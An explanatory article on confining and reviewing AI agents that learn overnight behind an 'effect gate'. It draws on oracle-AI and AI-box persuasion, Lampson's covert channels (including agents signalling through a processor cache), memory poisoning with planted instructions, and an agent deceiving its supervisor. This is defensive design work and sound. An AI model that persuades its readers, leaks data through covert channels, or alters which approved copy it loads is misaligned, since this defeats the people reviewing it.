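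Faults like this can take a while to notice. A failed order is obvious, but offline work tends to produce what *dreaming and the effect gate*, a 2026 article on a personal website, calls "silent drift". The robot may handle short glasses as well as before but break a tall one every few days. If the maker sends the same new weights to 10,000 homes, all of those robots start the day with the same fault, however reliable their gates are.

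### People who act on the results

Many overnight jobs end in a report, and the agent can act through the person who reads it, even while the gate is closed. For example, if the stock agent claims in its report that the supplier is about to raise its prices, the owner may order 200 crates that morning.

Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined an extreme version of this in a 2012 paper on "oracle AI", a system that affects the world only by answering questions. They concluded that such a system might be safer than an unrestricted one but could still be dangerous. A very capable oracle with the wrong goals could choose answers for their effect on the reader instead of their accuracy. Ten years earlier, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky played the part of a confined AI in text conversations and reported that he had talked two people into letting him out. He kept the conversations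 private, so his report is weak evidence about people in general and even weaker evidence about AI.

A mistake by the stock agent about the supplier's prices has the same result if nobody checks it. The agent doesn't need to be persuasive or have a goal involving the owner.

One precaution is to restrict the form of the output. A recommended order between 0 and 100 crates carries less than 7 bits of information, while a page of free text carries thousands and leaves far more room for persuasion. But a bare number leaves the owner without any reasoning to check. For routine orders, the best compromise is probably to show the number next to last month's sales figures, taken directly from the till.

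### Side effects of the computation itself

A computer that runs all night also uses power, gives off heat and slows down other programs on the same machine. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could let someone else's program work on private data without letting the program pass that data to its owner. A shop that gives its accounts to a tax program has this problem. Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three groups:

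- **Storage:** the program writes something that another program can read, at once or later.
- **Legitimate channels:** the program hides information in an output it is supposed to produce, such as the amount on its bill.
- **Covert channels:** the program uses something that nobody intended for communication, such as its effect on the computer's speed.

Lecture slides by Shmatikov, in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, add power consumption to the covert channels.

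Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously find every channel in even a moderately complex system. He proposed masking, in which the customer determines what goes into each known channel. Suppose an overnight job can end at any time in an eight-hour window, and an outsider can see when it ends to the nearest minute. The 480 possible finishing times can carry about 9 bits a night, so sending one megabyte would take about 2,500 years. If the operator releases every result at seven, regardless of when the job finishes, this channel carries no information.

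Masking every channel can slow a system considerably. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner replied to Lampson in 1975 that system designers could close the storage and legitimate channels with little loss of performance, but that closing the covert ones seemed to slow the system unreasonably. Lampson's less demanding alternative was to accept some leakage and limit its rate. A rate limit, like a hardware cap on outgoing data, does little to prevent an action, since a few bits are enough to trigger something that an accomplice has already prepared.

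A covert channel works only if an accomplice is watching it. The stock agent presumably has no accomplice, so the shop has little reason to worry about covert channels. They matter more when many copies of an agent share hardware, as when OpenAI's agents exchanged messages through a processor's cache. Some side effects need no accomplice. If the shop's freezer alarm runs on the same computer as the memory job, the job could delay the alarm by using all the processor's capacity. Limiting the job's share of the processor or running the alarm on a separate computer would prevent this.

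Lampson's first condition is harder to meet. A confined program "must be memoryless", meaning it keeps nothing from one run to the next, but an agent that learns overnight is designed to keep what it learns. Even if the operator closed every covert channel at night, the agent could still carry information out in its memory when the gate opened.

### Reviewing the changes before the gate opens

An operator can reduce the risk by holding the night's results for approval. The job writes its new notes or weights to a separate place, as Anthropic's "dreaming" feature does, and the agent keeps using the old ones until a person or program approves the change. Huang describes a similar process in which a job's output either passes a set of checks or goes into quarantine for a person to review. But keeping a separate copy doesn't help anyone decide which version is right.

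#### Comparing old and new

The documentation for OpenClaw, the agent that ran in the Airlock tests, describes several automatic checks on a rewritten memory file. The rewrite may drop only a limited fraction of the earlier entries, and every newly promoted entry must cite its source. OpenClaw also keeps the previous file and lists what it added, merged or replaced.

The false lemonade rule could pass all of these checks. If the agent has 200 notes, merging two of them affects 1% of the file, and the agent can cite two genuine sources for the new rule. Huang suggests checking whether a rewrite has reduced contradictions, but the false rule would do well on that test too, because it replaces two different order sizes with one. A person who opened both source notes would see the mistake at once. But if the job changed 150 notes and each took 30 seconds to check, the review would take 75 minutes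 every morning.

Comparing the weights shows which numbers changed and by how much, but a large change may be harmless and a small one may make the robot push glasses. The operator has to compare what the robot does before and after the change.

#### Testing in simulation

A useful test for the stock agent is to replay the past twelve weeks with the new notes. The agent would order 120 crates in weeks when the shop needed 40, and the error would be obvious. A false rule about Christmas might still pass, since no order in those twelve weeks would depend on it.

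The kitchen robot needs many more tests, because nobody can read its weights to find out which situations to try. 300 trials without a failure give 95% confidence that the robot fails less than 1% of the time. A robot that handles 100 objects a day could still drop nearly one a day. The tests also shouldn't use the world model that trained the network, because the glasses in that model slide. A different simulator might catch the error, and a slow trial on the real arm with a plastic glass almost certainly would.

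A simulation can also miss behaviour that appears only in the real world, as when the agent in Langlois and Everitt's experiment deceived its supervisor.

#### Restoring an earlier version

If an error gets into the agent's notes, the owner can restore last week's version, but this also removes everything useful the agent has learned since. The alternative is to remove only the bad entry. Chen and colleagues tested this by asking agents to repair their own memories. On average, the agents removed or neutralised the planted instruction in 86.3% of cases, but preserved all the notes they were supposed to keep in only 62.5%. They did both in 56.1%.

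Weights are easy to restore as a whole, but there is no equally simple way to remove one bad habit and keep the rest of the night's training. With either notes or weights, the owner needs to know when the error began to choose the right version. Restoring an earlier version also doesn't undo what the agent has already done, such as ordering the lemonade.

Wang and colleagues' agent keeps records of past tasks instead of storing rules. It writes guidance when a new task arrives and discards the guidance afterwards. This design had the highest success rate in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark. It prevents a false rule from staying in memory, though bad decisions in the records can still mislead the agent. It would also leave very little work for an overnight memory job.

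#### Who approves the change

If the agent approved its own changes, the review would add almost nothing. According to Huang, Xiaomi's MiMo Code has a separate agent write structured memory, which the main agent can only read. This prevents the main agent from rewriting its instructions while it works. But two agents that run on the same model may make the same mistakes, so the second is a weak check on the first.

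A human reviewer brings different judgement but may start approving everything after a few weeks without problems. An ordinary comparison program should produce the list of changes, because an agent that writes the list also chooses what the reviewer reads. For changes to the agent's weights, the reviewer needs test results, including the failures, and should release a change to a few robots before sending it to 10,000.

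If nobody has approved the change by seven, the safest rule is to open the gate with the old notes or weights in place. The shop can then work normally, and nobody has to rush the review. The agent must not be able to alter the approved copy or choose which copy loads, or it could bypass the review. This approval is separate from the manual reset that allows a stopped machine to start again, since checking that the kitchen is clear reveals nothing about the new weights.

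### What the delay is worth

A gate is still useful when the night's errors take effect in the morning, because it delays them. Without it, a false rule written at two in the morning could lead to an order a minute later. The gate holds that order until seven, when the owner is awake and may be able to cancel it before the supplier loads the van. It also lets the reviewer check one set of changes each morning instead of following every rewrite through the night.

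Many stored errors do no harm. In Chen and colleagues' tests, about four in ten of the planted instructions that stayed in memory didn't lead to the harmful result. A reviewer doesn't have to find every bad note on the first morning, and each check before the agent uses a bad note is another chance to catch it.

These seem good reasons to have a gate, provided someone uses the delay for review. If the gate opens at seven with no review, the main benefit left is that people are awake when things go wrong. Inspection works much better for the agent's notes than for its weights. The effect of a persuasive report is also hard to reverse, because restoring the agent's memory doesn't change what the report's reader believes.

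### Harm from not acting

Suppose the stock agent also monitors the shop's freezer temperature, and the freezer breaks down at one in the morning. The agent tries to message the owner, the gate blocks the message, and by seven the ice cream has melted. The gate's reliability calculation would count this as a success, because the gate blocked a command when it was supposed to.

The simplest solution is to leave emergencies to a separate device that doesn't learn and so doesn't need a gate, such as a thermostat that sends a text message when the temperature rises above a set level. This works for any emergency the designer can describe in advance, including smoke, a leak or a power cut.

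For less predictable problems, the gate could let the agent send one fixed message a night, such as "please check the shop". The agent could decide when to send it but couldn't choose the words or the recipient. At worst, a faulty agent would wake the owner every night, and the owner would start to ignore the messages.

An agent that guards a company's network is a harder case. If it stops responding to attacks every night from eleven to seven, an intruder only has to wait until eleven. The company could run two agents and let one process its records while the other stays on duty. That costs more, and the agent on duty can still act at night.

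A designer might also want the gate to open in an emergency. The signal should then come from a person with a key or from a separate sensor, not from the agent. An emergency may also interrupt training halfway through an update, so a robot would need to load its last approved weights before moving. Even with those weights, a kitchen robot that has only loaded dishwashers is unlikely to be much help in a fire and should probably stay on its dock. But patients in a care home may need a lifting robot at night, so the home should have a second robot or enough staff on duty to do the lifting before it closes the first robot's gate.
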